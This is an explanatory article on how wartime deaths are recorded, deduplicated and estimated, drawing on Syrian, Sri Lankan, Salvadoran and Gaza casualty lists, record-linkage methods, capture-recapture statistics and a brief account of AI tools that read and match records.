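# AI Tools in the Documentation of Wartime Atrocities

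## How deaths in war are recorded and why the lists are incomplete

Casualty recording means documenting each death in a war individually, with whatever details the recorder can establish. States have long kept account of their own dead soldiers, but Giger writes in *Casualty recording in armed conflict* that close attention to dead civilians on every side of a conflict was rare or inconsistent until recently. Today rights groups, hospitals, ministries, journalists and UN offices all keep records, which courts, truth commissions and families use to learn how many people died, who they were and who killed them. AI systems can now do some of the reading, comparing and searching involved, but whether they improve the records depends a good deal on how people make the lists and whom the lists miss.

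A casualty record is an entry about one reported death, usually with a name, age, sex, date and place. A casualty list is the set of casualty records that one source, such as a hospital, a ministry or a newspaper archive, has gathered.

### Who makes the lists

Organisations that record casualties differ mostly in the information that reaches them. *Practitioner Conformance with the Standards for Casualty Recording* (Brealey, 2020) studies four very different organisations. Nigeria Watch, a research project at the University of Ibadan, records every casualty reported in ten national daily newspapers, including road accidents, so it misses killings that none of them covered. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm from military action, works remotely, using local media and social media posts. The Crisis Tracker receives reports of attacks mainly by high-frequency radio, from more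 than 120 communities in the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The Forensic Anthropology Foundation of Guatemala recovers remains decades after the killings and uses genetics, among other methods, to match them to profiles that relatives have supplied.

Hospital and morgue records are strong evidence because staff see the bodies, but they cover only the dead who are brought there. After the chemical attack near Damascus in August 2013, France counted only identified victims whom hospitals and morgues had confirmed, while the United States drew on reports of bodies from various sources. *14 Questions about Counting Casualties in Syria* (Gohdes, Price and Ball) uses this example to explain why death tolls for the same event differ.

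Government lists can include deaths that rights groups have not recorded. The Syrian government gave the UN a list that ran to March 2012 and held 2,470 records complete enough to use. None is marked as female, which suggests that the list covers soldiers and police more than the general public. About two thirds of the people on it appear on no Syrian rights group's list, based on figures in *Updated Statistical Analysis of Documentation of Killings in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2014), by Price, Gohdes and Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights violations.

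The Syrian rights groups built networks of activists and witnesses and, where they could, checked reports against hospital and cemetery records and with families. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) had no access to Syrian territory and followed the war remotely through its own contacts.

### What a recorder needs before entering a death

Every Casualty Worldwide, a British charity, published the Standards for Casualty Recording in 2016 after a three-year consultation with thirty organisations. The 58 standards are divided into those recorders "must" meet and those they "should" meet. The main obligation on verification is to have a process of corroboration. The charity's *Corroboration in casualty recording* describes this as typically taking two steps. The recorder first asks whether the account is plausible and free of contradictions, then checks it against independent sources. These can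 be of one kind (three articles by different reporters with different primary sources) or of several (a video, a press report and a witness). The recorder may confirm the account, reject it, or conclude that more than one version is equally possible.

Under the Standards, recorders should use several independent sources where possible, though no specific number is required. They should not reject a source because it offers little information, and they should indicate when a death they publish is not yet fully corroborated.

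OHCHR's *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019) sets a stricter standard. Before accepting any piece of information, a recorder should generally corroborate it with two additional sources that are independent and reliable. If the original source is a reliable primary one, such as an eyewitness, one additional source may be enough, and this can be the recorder's own observation of injuries that fit the account. In exceptional cases, a detailed account from a victim or eyewitness can stand alone if it fits the known facts of the incident and a pattern of similar ones. Together, the evidence must give "reasonable grounds to believe" that the deaths happened at the stated place and date in connection with the conflict, a standard well below that for a criminal conviction.

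In recording deaths, the independence of sources matters more than their number. Several outlets that carry one news agency's story count as a single source, a problem OHCHR calls circular reporting.

Organisations that record deaths do not always follow the Standards. All four that Brealey visited or interviewed had a corroboration process and a way to avoid duplicates, but none graded the reliability of its sources on a scale, although the Standards recommend it. Those that regularly recorded deaths from a single source did not explicitly mark the entries as single-source, though a careful reader could work it out from the sources or the narrative. These organisations already knew the Standards and had agreed to an assessment, so others are unlikely to do better.

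Missing names make it hard to combine casualty lists. Under the OHCHR guidance, the minimum data for a casualty are the place, date and type of incident, the number of people, the cause, their status as civilians or fighters, and the alleged perpetrator. A name is desirable but not required, because leaving out unnamed people can skew the record, for example where most of them are women and children. But without a name it is usually impossible to tell whether two lists describe the same person, so a verified death can still be left out of any total that combines lists. In Syria, tens of thousands of records were left out for this reason.

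### Why the lists are never random samples

The chance that a death in war is recorded depends on who died, where, how, and who survived to talk about it. Statisticians call the resulting distortion selection bias. Pollsters can generalize from a random sample to a whole country because everyone had a known chance of being selected, but casualty lists are not random samples.

Some deaths go unrecorded for simple reasons. Recorders can be kidnapped, as Razan Zaitouneh was in Douma in December 2013, along with three colleagues. Zaitouneh, a lawyer, had co-founded the Violations Documentation Centre (VDC), one of the main Syrian recording groups. Some killings leave no witnesses except the perpetrators, and some witnesses keep quiet. Millions of Syrians fled to other parts of the country, where local sources often did not recognise the displaced people who died. Heavy weapons left other bodies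 unidentifiable. Electricity and phone networks fail, and destroyed registry offices cannot issue death certificates.

Publicity also affects which deaths are recorded. Price and colleagues point out that well-known victims and people who die in large groups tend to attract attention, whereas recorders are likely to miss a single person killed quietly in a remote part of the country. The coastal province of Tartus shows this. Most Syrian rights groups had trouble getting information out of areas loyal to the government, and nearly all the documented killings in Tartus come from the VDC alone. The exception is May 2013, when three groups recorded victims of an alleged massacre at Banias. The VDC plainly had sources in Tartus that the others lacked, but nobody can tell from the lists how many killings it missed there.

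The four main rights groups together documented 189,739 killings up to April 2014. Only 4,877 of these were on all four lists, and 60% were on just one, though one group's records stop a year early, which makes the overlap look smaller. Raw lists are therefore a poor basis for comparing months or regions. Recorded deaths may fall because there was less killing or because recorders lost their contacts. Where recording gets harder as the fighting gets worse, recorded deaths can even fall while actual deaths rise.

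### Counts, estimates and surveys

A documented count is the number of people who appear on at least one list, after analysts have removed duplicates. If the records are sound, it is a lower bound on the number of deaths.

To estimate the total number of deaths, statisticians use the overlap between lists to infer how many deaths no list recorded. This method is called capture-recapture, or multiple systems estimation when there are three or more lists. The estimate comes with a range and depends on the statistical model used, and it does not name the unrecorded dead.

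Household surveys estimate deaths without relying on lists. Interviewers ask a sample of households in each region who has died, and researchers scale the answers up to the whole population. This can capture people who died of hunger or untreated illness because of the war, whom most casualty lists exclude. But a survey doesn't produce a list of victims, and it misses families with no survivors to interview. The best-known example is a 2006 study in *The Lancet*, which estimated that the war in Iraq had directly or indirectly caused more than 650,000 Iraqi deaths. New Lines' *Tallying Syria's War Dead* notes that the study's method is still disputed nearly twenty years later.

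### Syria's published totals

The figures below for Syria include both documented counts and an estimate, and are easy to misread as a single rising series. HRDAG's statisticians did the analysis for all of them at OHCHR's request.

| Figure | Period, from March 2011 | What it is | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59,648 | to November 2012 | Documented count, civilians and fighters, seven lists | Deaths on no list; records without a name, date or place |
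| 92,901 | to April 2013 | Documented count, civilians and fighters, eight lists | The same, including 37,988 incomplete records |
| 191,369 | to April 2014 | Documented count, civilians and fighters, five lists | The same, including 51,953 incomplete records |
| 350,209 | to March 2021 | Documented count, civilians and fighters, eight lists | Deaths on no list; incomplete records |
| 281,443 to 337,971 | to March 2021 | Estimated range for civilians, on a list or not | Fighters; indirect deaths; missing people without a confirmed death |

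Documented death counts can grow partly because deaths from earlier periods are added later. *Updated Statistical Analysis of Documentation of Killings in the Syrian Arab Republic* (Price, Klingner and colleagues, 2013) breaks down the increase from 59,648 to 92,901 documented deaths. Of the added deaths, 26,906 occurred in the five additional months of war covered by the second count. The other 6,347 occurred in the period the first count had already covered, and were added through a group's newly shared list, late reports, and better matching of records.

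The same thing happened on a larger scale a year later. Of the 191,369 killings in the 2014 count, 61,816 took place between May 2013 and April 2014. The other 129,553 took place in the period for which the previous count had recorded 92,901, an increase of 39%. Taking the difference between the two totals as the toll of the third year would have overstated that year's recorded killings by more than half.

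Price and colleagues describe 191,369 as a minimum, but also warn that it may slightly overcount the deaths that people reported. The count may contain duplicates that the reviewers missed, accidents and illnesses entered as killings, people who later turned up alive, and fabricated records of deaths that did not happen or people who did not exist. It can still be a minimum because it leaves out all the deaths that nobody recorded. The Syrian groups had given HRDAG fewer than 1,000 examples of inaccurate records, which makes the overcount look small, but nobody had measured the error rate.

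In June 2022, OHCHR estimated that 306,887 civilians had died in ten years of conflict in Syria (UN News, 2022). The range of 281,443 to 337,971 is a 95% credible interval, meaning that, given the data and assuming the model is correct, there is a 95% chance that the true number lies inside it. *Civilian deaths in the Syrian Arab Republic* (OHCHR, 2023) gives the formal account. This range cannot be compared directly with the older figure of 191,369 to show how much the toll rose, because the older figure includes fighters as well as civilians and stops seven years earlier.

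The right comparison is with the documented count for the same decade, which includes 350,209 people. OHCHR classed 143,350 of them as civilians, meaning that at least one source listed them as civilian and none listed them as non-civilian. It classed another 138,975 as non-civilians by the same test. The sources conflicted on the status of 44,768 people and gave no status for the remaining 23,116.

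OHCHR describes the gap between 143,350 and 306,887, which is 163,537 people, as civilian deaths that nobody documented. That is a little loose, because the statisticians also estimated a probable status for people whose status was unknown or contradictory, and some of those must have been classed as civilians. So some of the 163,537 probably do have a record and a name, but there was no agreement that they were civilians.

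The estimate also changes the picture of where civilians died. Dar'a and Dayr al-Zawr provinces had similar numbers of documented civilian deaths, but OHCHR estimates far more undocumented deaths in Dayr al-Zawr, bringing its total to 38,041, the third-highest of any province. Islamic State besieged government-held parts of Dayr al-Zawr city from 2014 to 2017, and its violence probably kept recorders from working. No standard multiplier converts documented deaths into a total. For deaths in Syrian detention between 2011 and 2015, HRDAG's *Syria* gives 12,270 documented deaths and an estimated total of 17,723, a ratio of 1.4. For civilian deaths over the decade, the ratio is 2.1.

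OHCHR has not published the list of names behind its figures, according to Airwars' *Is a final Syrian civilian casualty count possible?* (2025). It may have good reasons, since publishing details can endanger sources and relatives. But while the list is private, families cannot search it, and outside statisticians cannot check which records HRDAG joined together. Missing people are another gap in the records. After the Assad government fell, the Syrian Network for Human Rights still counted more than 110,000 detained or disappeared people as unaccounted for, and its founder believes most of them are dead.

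### Where AI enters

Much of the work behind these totals is reading records. The records for the UN's 2022 figures described causes of death in 38,943 different ways. Analysts coded the 200 most frequent descriptions by hand, sorted the rest by keyword, and put 3,286 that they could not place under "unknown". Language models, which are AI systems trained on text, are well suited to this work. They can read, translate and compare records, and extract names and dates from a hospital register or a witness statement, though they may get these details wrong.

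Language models can also compare names across lists. For the 2013 Syrian count, HRDAG had already trained a simpler program on an Arabic-speaking expert's decisions about which records matched.

Images and video require a different tool, a vision model, which is an AI system that detects, classifies or describes what they show. Syrians filmed so much of their war that some called it the first YouTube war, and archivists have collected far more footage than investigators can watch. A vision model can search this footage for a type of munition, a damaged hospital or a body on a street. Investigators still need other evidence to match the body to a name on a list.

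## Deciding which records describe the same person

Producing a documented count requires deciding which casualty records describe the same person. Statisticians call this record linkage, or deduplication when all the records come from a single list. A missed match causes one person to be counted twice, while a false match combines the records of two different people and leaves one of them out of the count.

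It is often unclear whether records describe the same person. *Unique Entity Estimation with Application to the Syrian Conflict* (Chen, Shrivastava and Steorts, 2017) reproduces three entries from the Violations Documentation Centre for a woman named Zainab who died in Homs in October 2011. Two agree on her given name, family name and date of death. The third has no family name, a date two days later and a different place within the city. Human experts concluded that all three described the same woman, but a program that required an exact match on name and date would have counted two women.

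### Why rare matches make this hard

Two lists of 10,000 records each give 100 million possible pairs. If 5,000 people are on both lists, one pair in 20,000 is a true match. Suppose a program finds all 5,000 true matches and wrongly joins only one in 100,000 of the other pairs. It then makes about 1,000 false matches. Its recall (the share of true matches that it finds) is 100%, but its precision (the share of declared matches that are true) is 5,000 out of 6,000, or 83%.

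Ordinary accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a program that declared no matches would classify 99.995% of these pairs correctly. For this reason, *Detecting duplicates in a homicide registry using a Bayesian partitioning approach* (Sadinle, 2014) uses precision and recall.

Precision falls as the lists get longer. If both lists double in length, and so does the number of people they share, there are 10,000 true matches but 400 million pairs. The same error rate then produces 4,000 false matches, and precision falls to 71%. The Syrian lists that Chen and colleagues used held 354,996 records, or about 63 billion pairs. Just computing the similarity of each pair would have taken more than eight days on a machine with 28 processor cores.

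### Cleaning the records

Linkage starts with making the lists comparable. *Technical Memo for Amnesty International Report on Deaths in Detention* (Price, Gohdes and Ball, 2016) describes how HRDAG did this for Syria. Although the memo is about deaths in detention, the linkage covered every killing on four groups' lists, 413,954 records in all. Some lists gave a birth year in the age column, so analysts converted these to ages at death. Some gave a neighbourhood and others only a province, so analysts mapped the more specific locations to provinces. As in the UN counts, they left out incomplete records, in this case any that lacked a date, a place or at least two words of the victim's name.

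HRDAG had to do much more by hand for its Sri Lankan work. HRDAG's *Project Goal* describes the early months, when the group had 39,842 records from 23 sources. Some sources listed a whole family in one table cell, which staff split into one record per person. They moved titles and family relationships out of the name field, and used words such as "Mr." or "daughter" to fill in a missing sex. They looked up more than 2,600 place names one at a time, partly on the weather site AccuWeather because it listed many small villages. About 530 place names, affecting 1,176 records, still had no location afterwards.

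Mistakes at this stage can determine whether two records match. If one source writes the day first and another the month first, 3 May can be read as 5 March, and two records of the same death appear two months apart. HRDAG therefore split every date into separate day, month and year fields and checked that no day was above 31, no month above 12 and no year outside the war. These checks catch impossible dates but not a swap like this one. The better safeguard is that HRDAG can trace each record to the page and line of its source, so a reviewer who doubts a date can check it.

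### Blocking

Analysts first narrow the 63 billion pairs to those with some chance of matching, a step called blocking. The simplest way is to compare only records that agree exactly on one or two fields, such as province and year of death. But an error in one of those fields permanently separates two records of the same person, because pairs excluded at this step are never compared later.

In *Blocking Methods Applied to Casualty Records from the Syrian Conflict*, Sadosky, Shrivastava and colleagues (2015) tested blocking methods on 296,245 Syrian records with four usable fields: the full Arabic name, date of death, province and sex. They treated the pairs that HRDAG's staff had matched by hand as correct and measured what share of those pairs each method kept together.

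Exact agreement never kept more than 30% of the matches in a subset of 20,000 records. That figure is rough because the subset held only 75 known matches, and elsewhere the paper puts the loss at about half. Rules that combined date and province kept around 80%. A method that grouped records by the letter fragments they contain kept 60% on the subset, but only 40% on the full data at a workable block size.

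The method that worked was minhashing, which also starts from letter fragments. A program cuts each record into short overlapping strings, so that "Toronto" becomes TO, OR, RO, ON, NT and TO. It then sorts the records into buckets so that the chance of two records landing in the same bucket equals the share of fragments they have in common. One misspelt letter changes only a few fragments, so two records that differ by a letter still have a good chance of landing together. With many rounds of sorting, the method missed fewer than 1% of the known matches, and a run took ten minutes.

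The blocking method's precision was close to zero, which is tolerable at this stage because the next step is meant to remove pairs that don't match. But records also often fell into several buckets, so analysts could not link each bucket separately and add up the results. For this reason, Sadosky and colleagues did not produce a death count.

Price and colleagues instead wrote 33 rules, each with three conditions, and kept any pair that met at least one. One rule requires the same sex, date of death and location. Another requires the same location and the same first four and last four letters of the name in English. A pair that fails one rule because of a typing error will usually still meet another. The rules cut 85 billion pairs to 44.4 million and lost only 0.4% of the matches that reviewers had found by hand.

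The true loss is probably higher than 0.4%, because the test counts only matches that reviewers found within small groups of records with similar names, places and dates. Reviewers would rarely have compared two records of the same person that looked quite different, for example because one gave a nickname and the wrong province.

### Scoring a pair

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the classic scoring rule in 1969. For each field, the rule uses the probability *m* that the field agrees when two records describe the same person, and the probability *u* that it agrees when they describe different people. If the field agrees, the evidence for a match is the ratio *m*/*u*. If it disagrees, the evidence is (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*), which is normally well below one. The logarithm of the ratio, usually to base 2, is the field's match weight, and the pair's score is the sum of the weights for all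 the fields.

The figures below are invented for illustration. They describe two records that agree on everything except the month of death.

| Field | *m* | *u* | This pair | Ratio | Match weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given name | 0.90 | 0.01 | agrees | 90 | +6.5 |
| Family name | 0.90 | 0.005 | agrees | 180 | +7.5 |
| Province | 0.95 | 0.10 | agrees | 9.5 | +3.2 |
| Month of death | 0.80 | 0.02 | disagrees | 0.20 | −2.3 |
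| All four fields | | | | about 31,400 | +14.9 |

Evidence like this is about 31,400 times likelier if the two records describe one person than if they describe two, but it isn't conclusive, because far more pairs of records don't match than do. If two lists of 10,000 records each have 5,000 people in common, there are about 20,000 non-matching pairs for every matching one. Dividing 31,400 by 20,000 gives odds of roughly 1.6 to 1, or a 61% chance that the records match. If the month had also agreed, the chance would have been 99.7%.

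Under the rule, pairs above an upper cut-off count as matches and pairs below a lower one count as non-matches. A person reviews the pairs in between, including the one in the table.

Analysts can estimate *m* and *u* without hand-labelled examples by fitting a model that treats the pairs as a mixture of matches and non-matches. But adding the weights is valid only if the fields are independent of one another, and in war they often aren't. For example, two brothers killed by the same shell share a family name, a province and a month of death. Three of the four fields then agree because the brothers were related and died together, so the score is far too high for two different people.

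The simplest version of the rule also treats every disagreement alike. Sadinle instead sorts disagreements into levels, since "Rodrigez" is more likely to be a misspelling of "Rodriguez" than of "Ramirez". Sadinle recommends giving rare names more weight than common ones, but did not build this in.

### Human labels and a classifier

For Syria, HRDAG trained a program to reproduce people's decisions about which records matched. A reviewer sorted each small group of records with similar names, places and dates into clusters, one per person. Every pair of records within a cluster counted as a match, which gave 128,741 matches. Pairing records from different clusters gave 427,638 non-matches.

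Some reviewers read the records in Arabic and others in Google's English translation. When two of them judged the same pairs, they agreed on 95% to 96%, whichever languages they read. Because most pairs are non-matches, two people would agree fairly often by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, is about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good, but it measures only consistency, and reviewers looking at the same two records with little detail can all make the same mistake.

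The program was a gradient-boosted tree model, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each one correcting the errors of those before it. It worked from 32 comparisons between the two records. The most useful included:

- how many letters one would have to insert or delete to turn one full name into the other, after putting the parts of each name in alphabetical order
- the share of first, middle and last names that the two records have in common
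- the share of words in common in the Arabic descriptions of the place
- the number of days between the two dates of death
- whether the year, the month and the province agree exactly

HRDAG trained the model on about four fifths of the labelled pairs and tested it on the other 115,915. The model classified 30,599 of the test pairs as matches, and reviewers had also labelled 27,510 of those as matches, so precision was 90%. It missed 4,521 of the 32,031 pairs that reviewers had labelled as matches, so recall was 86%.

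These results are better than they look in one respect, because HRDAG had left out obvious non-matches and the test consisted of hard cases. The model disagreed with the human label on 6.6% of pairs, while human reviewers disagreed with each other on 4% to 5%. Some of the disagreements counted as model errors are probably due to the difficulty of the pairs.

The 90% precision was measured on the test sample and may not hold for the finished Syrian list. Matches made up 28% of the test pairs but are far rarer among the 44.4 million pairs that the model went on to score. Even if every one of the 413,954 records belonged to a set of four describing one person, only about 1.4% of those pairs would be matches. Most of the extra non-matches are easy to reject, so precision need not fall sharply.

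Chen and colleagues estimated the number of distinct people without deciding which records described the same person. They used minhashing to sample 452,728 of the 63 billion pairs, which took 127 seconds, and had a different kind of classifier label each sampled pair as a match or not. They knew from hand-labelled pairs that the sampling caught about 83% of matches, and they corrected for the rest. Their estimate was 191,874 people, with a standard deviation of 1,772, compared with HRDAG's published count of 191,369.

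The two figures are very close, but they are not independent, because the classifier was trained on labels from HRDAG's own reviewers. Any tendency those reviewers had to match too many or too few records would affect both figures. The data also differed slightly, since Chen and colleagues used four lists and the published count used five. The result does show that a small set of labels can replace a great deal of hand-matching.

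### From pairs to people

Scores for pairs of records do not yet give a list of people, because decisions about pairs can contradict each other. Sadinle illustrates this with three made-up records of a José Flores killed in 1981 in the same municipality. The first dates the death to 29 January, the second to February with no day, and the third to 20 March. Records one and two appear to describe the same man, and so do records two and three, but records one and three, dated nearly two months apart, do not. It is unclear whether the records describe one, two or three men.

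If every plausible pair of records is linked, a chain of pairs on a large list can run through dozens of records and merge people who have little in common. To avoid this, HRDAG clustered the Syrian records in two stages. It first linked every pair that the model had scored above 0.4, which produced large, loose groups. Within each group, it then treated each record as its own cluster and repeatedly merged the most similar clusters, stopping when the average distance between clusters passed a set limit. Because the limit applies to the average, one strong match cannot merge two otherwise dissimilar clusters.

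HRDAG then merged each cluster into a single record. Where the sources disagreed, it took the most common value for each field and broke ties at random. This is reasonable for counting, but the final record of a death can combine one source's date with another's place, which no witness reported together. Anyone using a single death as evidence has to go back to the original entries.

### Keeping many possible linkages

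HRDAG's Syrian procedure makes one final decision about how to group the records in each cluster, even when the right grouping is uncertain. The memo on deaths in detention creates 25 versions of the data to account for missing information about whether a victim died in custody, but all 25 use the same linkage. A Bayesian approach also represents uncertainty about the linkage by producing thousands of plausible groupings of the records, with more probable groupings appearing more often.

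Sadinle developed such a method for the list of victims reported to the UN Truth Commission for El Salvador, which took testimony in 1992 and 1993 about killings in the civil war of 1980 to 1991. Several relatives or friends could report the same victim, and most were remembering events from years before. The list survived only as photocopies until Amelia Hoover Green, then a doctoral student, scanned it and converted it to text. It had 5,395 records with a full name, and no field was completely reliable.

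Ten records can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and fifteen in more than 1.3 billion, so Sadinle first ruled out pairs that were plainly different people, such as those with very different names. Pairs from distant municipalities were also ruled out, unless the municipalities had similar names. Clerks in a central office had to choose among six places with "San Francisco" in their names and could have picked the wrong one. Of 14.6 million pairs, 759 remained in question.

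The program then takes one record at a time and calculates how well it fits each existing group, multiplying the likelihood ratios from the Fellegi-Sunter rule across all the records in the group. Starting a new group, for a person not already listed, has a fixed weight of one. The program assigns the record at random in proportion to these weights and repeats this for the whole list thousands of times. Because it always works with complete groups, the records for José Flores may describe one man in some rounds and two in others, but the matches within each round are always consistent.

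The analyst also has to state beforehand how reliable each field is. For El Salvador, Sadinle assumed that two records of one victim would agree exactly on the year of death at least 85% of the time, and on the day at least 70%. In the José Flores example, if the analyst assumes that witnesses are unreliable about dates, the method mostly treats the three records as one man. If dates are assumed accurate, it treats them as two men, with the February record equally likely to belong with January or March.

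For the Truth Commission's list, the method gave between 5,001 and 5,015 distinct victims with 90% probability, so about 7% of the records were duplicates. The range is narrow partly because early filtering left only 1,035 records with any possible match. It also takes the reliability settings as given. Sadinle compared the results with 735 records sorted by hand and found that small changes to the settings shifted precision somewhat. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than fourteen people, though there is no reason to think it is very large.

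Sadinle (2018), in *Bayesian Propagation of Record Linkage Uncertainty into Population Size Estimation*, applied the method to three lists of killings of civilians in the department of San Salvador, from the Catholic archdiocese's legal aid office, a Salvadoran human rights commission and the Truth Commission. According to the method, the lists' 2,089 records described between 1,892 and 1,906 distinct killings, with 99% probability. Analysts can then estimate unrecorded deaths from each saved linkage and average the results, so that the final range reflects uncertainty about the matching. A small trusted team can also do the linkage and pass on the groupings without names, which is an advantage when a leaked list could endanger witnesses.

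Matching is difficult when there are many records. Sadinle's program took 35 seconds for San Salvador, but it depends on ruling out nearly every pair in advance. Sadosky and colleagues estimated that the fastest Bayesian method they knew of would take 12 to 24 hours for a single block of 500 Syrian records.

### Sri Lanka and the choice to undercount

In May 2026 HRDAG and the International Truth and Justice Project (ITJP), which collects testimony from Tamils around the world, published the Sri Lanka Dead and Disappeared database. It covers October 1987 to March 1990, when Indian troops were deployed in the country's north and east. According to Tamil Guardian's *New database documents over 10,000 Tamils killed and disappeared during IPKF period*, ITJP released the records from this period first because the people who remember it are getting older.

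ITJP and HRDAG's *Naming Sri Lanka's Dead and Disappeared* (2026) describes more than 158,000 records that the two groups have gathered since 2018 from over 65 sources in Tamil, Sinhala and English. Just over 15,500 of them named a victim and fell within the chosen period and region. Linking records of the same person reduced these to 10,427 people, so about a third of the records were duplicates. The list, which ITJP's staff reviewed before publication, includes fighters as well as civilians, and the Indian forces did not necessarily kill everyone on it.

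Michelle Dukich, an analyst, did much of the matching by hand, and explains why in HRDAG's *The Names that Don’t Match* (2026). A Tamil or Sinhala name can be spelled many ways in English. One source may record a person under a militant nickname, another under part of a name, and a third only as somebody's relative. Families who had fled often reported a disappearance years later and were unsure of the date, and repeated displacement made the places uncertain too. Dukich sorted the records by first name, then re-sorted them by last name, village, age and date, since each order puts different likely matches next to each other. For each likely match she made a representative record, then went through the list again.

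If two records might describe the same person, she merges them unless there is strong evidence that they are separate victims. Governments often attack casualty databases by pointing to duplicate names, and Sri Lanka's government still denies the scale of the killing. She would rather have a total that is too low than one that officials can discredit by finding a few repeated entries. The Syrian model leaned the other way, at least on its test pairs, where it missed more matches than it wrongly identified.

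Dukich's rule is the right one for a claim of the form "at least 10,427 people", but when two victims share a common name and a village, merging them removes one from the public record, and that person's family may search and find only the other. HRDAG lets relatives submit details such as a date of birth or a fuller name, which can lead it to separate the records again. This helps only those victims whose relatives are alive, know about the database and are willing to come forward. The rule also affects any later estimate of unrecorded deaths, because false matches between lists make the lists seem to overlap more than they do.

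The figure of 10,427 comes without a range, so a reader cannot tell how many of the merges were doubtful. Publishing the number of doubtful merges would take little work and would show how much the rule lowers the total. It would also be useful if HRDAG extends the database to more of the war, as it hopes to, since the published period accounts for about a tenth of the 158,000 records.

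## Estimating the deaths no list recorded

Once analysts have decided which records describe the same person, they can use capture-recapture to estimate how many people are on no list.

The method was first used to count wildlife. To estimate the number of fish in a pond, a biologist catches some, tags them, puts them back and later makes a second catch. The smaller the share of tagged fish in the second catch, the more fish probably escaped both times. In a war, each casualty list serves as a catch, and a person on two lists corresponds to a tagged fish caught again.

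### Two lists

Suppose a hospital's list names 600 people who died in a town, a rights group's list names 400, and 200 people are on both. The hospital's list includes half of the people the rights group found. If the rights group's list is a fair cross-section of everyone who died, the hospital has recorded half of all the deaths, and the total is 1,200. Together the two lists name 800 people, so 400 are on neither.

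The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Let *N* be the unknown number of deaths, *A* and *B* the sizes of the two lists, and *M* the number of people on both. A person's chance of being on the first list is *A*/*N*, and on the second *B*/*N*. If the lists are independent, the chance of being on both is the product of the two, so *M* should be about *N* × (*A*/*N*) × (*B*/*N*), which simplifies to *A* × *B*/*N*. Rearranging gives:

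*N* = (*A* × *B*) / *M*

Statisticians call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. It is right, apart from chance variation, only under these conditions:

- The population is closed. Both lists cover the same place and period, and every death had some chance of reaching a list.
- The matching is correct, and every record describes a real death.
- The lists are independent, so being on one doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other.
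- Everyone who died had the same chance of being on a given list, though one list may be far more complete than the other.

The method requires that every death could have reached a list. As Jewell, Spagat and Jewell point out in *Capture-Recapture Estimation of War Deaths*, it can therefore only estimate deaths that a list could have captured but by chance did not. If a massacre left no witness who would ever talk to anyone, the estimate leaves out those deaths, however good the statistics are.

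Missed matches between the lists lower *M* and raise the estimate, while false matches do the reverse.

### Why casualty lists are rarely independent

Whether a death reaches a list depends mainly on trust and logistics, according to Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle (2019) in *Capture-Recapture for Casualty Estimation and Beyond*. Survivors have to trust an interviewer enough to describe traumatic events, and the interviewer has to be able to reach them. Trust and access both vary between organisations and communities.

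In Guatemala, Catholic researchers took testimony in religious communities in the mid-1990s. A few years earlier, a coalition of groups mostly on the political left had taken testimony in communities that had supported the guerrillas. People who trusted one project tended not to talk to the other, so the two lists overlapped less than independent lists would have, and a simple two-list estimate would have been too high. The analysts had a third source and allowed for the dependence between the lists. The three sources documented more than 54,000 killings, and the analysts estimated a total of more than 132,000.

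When one group copies records from another group's list, the overlap between the lists becomes too large and the estimate too low. HRDAG received several versions of the Syrian groups' lists over the years, and noticed that the overlap between two lists sometimes jumped from one version to the next. The new records on one list exactly matched records on the other, and one group confirmed that it copied what the others had published. Copying is sensible for a group that wants a complete list, and analysts can remove the copied records if the group has noted where each one came from.

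Lists can be dependent even when nobody copies anything and no witness prefers one organisation to another. Jewell and colleagues give an example with two kinds of victim, illustrated here with 1,000 deaths. Half are well-known people who always get onto both lists. The other half have an even chance of getting onto each list, independently. Each list then holds about 750 people, and about 625 people are on both. The formula gives 750 × 750 / 625, or 900 deaths, which is 100 too few. The three counts can't reveal the error, because two independent lists drawn from 900 deaths would produce the same numbers.

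### Three lists and an empty cell

A third list makes some of this dependence visible. Gaza is a good example because the data are public. Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, used three lists of people killed by injury between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024:

- The Palestinian health ministry's hospital list held 22,347 people whom staff had identified, with their ID numbers, names, ages and sex.
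- An online survey that the ministry set up for relatives to report deaths held 7,581 people, also with ID numbers.
- The researchers collected 3,190 people themselves from obituaries on social media pages such as "Martyrs of Gaza". These usually gave a name, an age, and a date or place of death.

Jamaluddine told Al-Monitor (2025) that the team kept only deaths that relatives, a morgue or a hospital had confirmed. ID numbers make it fairly easy to match the hospital list to the survey. Obituaries usually have no ID numbers, so matching them depends on names and other details, which causes the same difficulties as it did with the Syrian and Sri Lankan lists.

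After matching, the lists documented 29,271 people. Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, give the number with each pattern of listing:

| Hospital list | Ministry survey | Obituaries | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 19,048 |
| no | yes | no | 5,104 |
| no | no | yes | 1,469 |
| yes | yes | no | 1,929 |
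| yes | no | yes | 1,173 |
| no | yes | yes | 351 |
| yes | yes | yes | 197 |
| no | no | no | unknown |

Jewell and colleagues recommend starting with every possible two-list estimate. Here, the hospital list and the survey give about 79,700 deaths, the hospital list and the obituaries about 52,000, and the survey and the obituaries about 44,100. If the lists were independent and everyone had the same chance of being listed, these estimates would be close together, but they differ by more than chance can explain.

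A log-linear model allows for dependence between lists. It treats the logarithm of each count in the table as the sum of a base term, a term for each list, a term for each pair of lists and a term for all three together. Seven known counts can't uniquely determine these eight terms, so analysts usually drop the term for all three lists. The estimated number of people on no list is then the product of the three counts of people on exactly one list and the count of people on all three, divided by the product of the three counts of people on exactly two. For Gaza this gives about 35,400 people on no list and a total of about 64,700.

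Among people with an obituary, 14% of those on the hospital list were also in the survey, compared with 19% of those not on the hospital list. The odds of being in the survey were therefore 0.70 times as high for people on the hospital list. This may be because a family whose relative had already passed through a hospital morgue had less reason to fill in a form. Dropping the three-way term means assuming that the same 0.70 applies to people without an obituary.

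Nobody can check the figure for people without an obituary, because calculating it requires knowing how many of them were on neither the hospital list nor the survey, which is the number the analysts are trying to estimate. If the true figure were 1, meaning the two lists were independent among these people, about 50,400 people would be on no list and the total would be about 79,700. If it were 0.5, the total would be about 54,500. Both values fit the seven known counts exactly.

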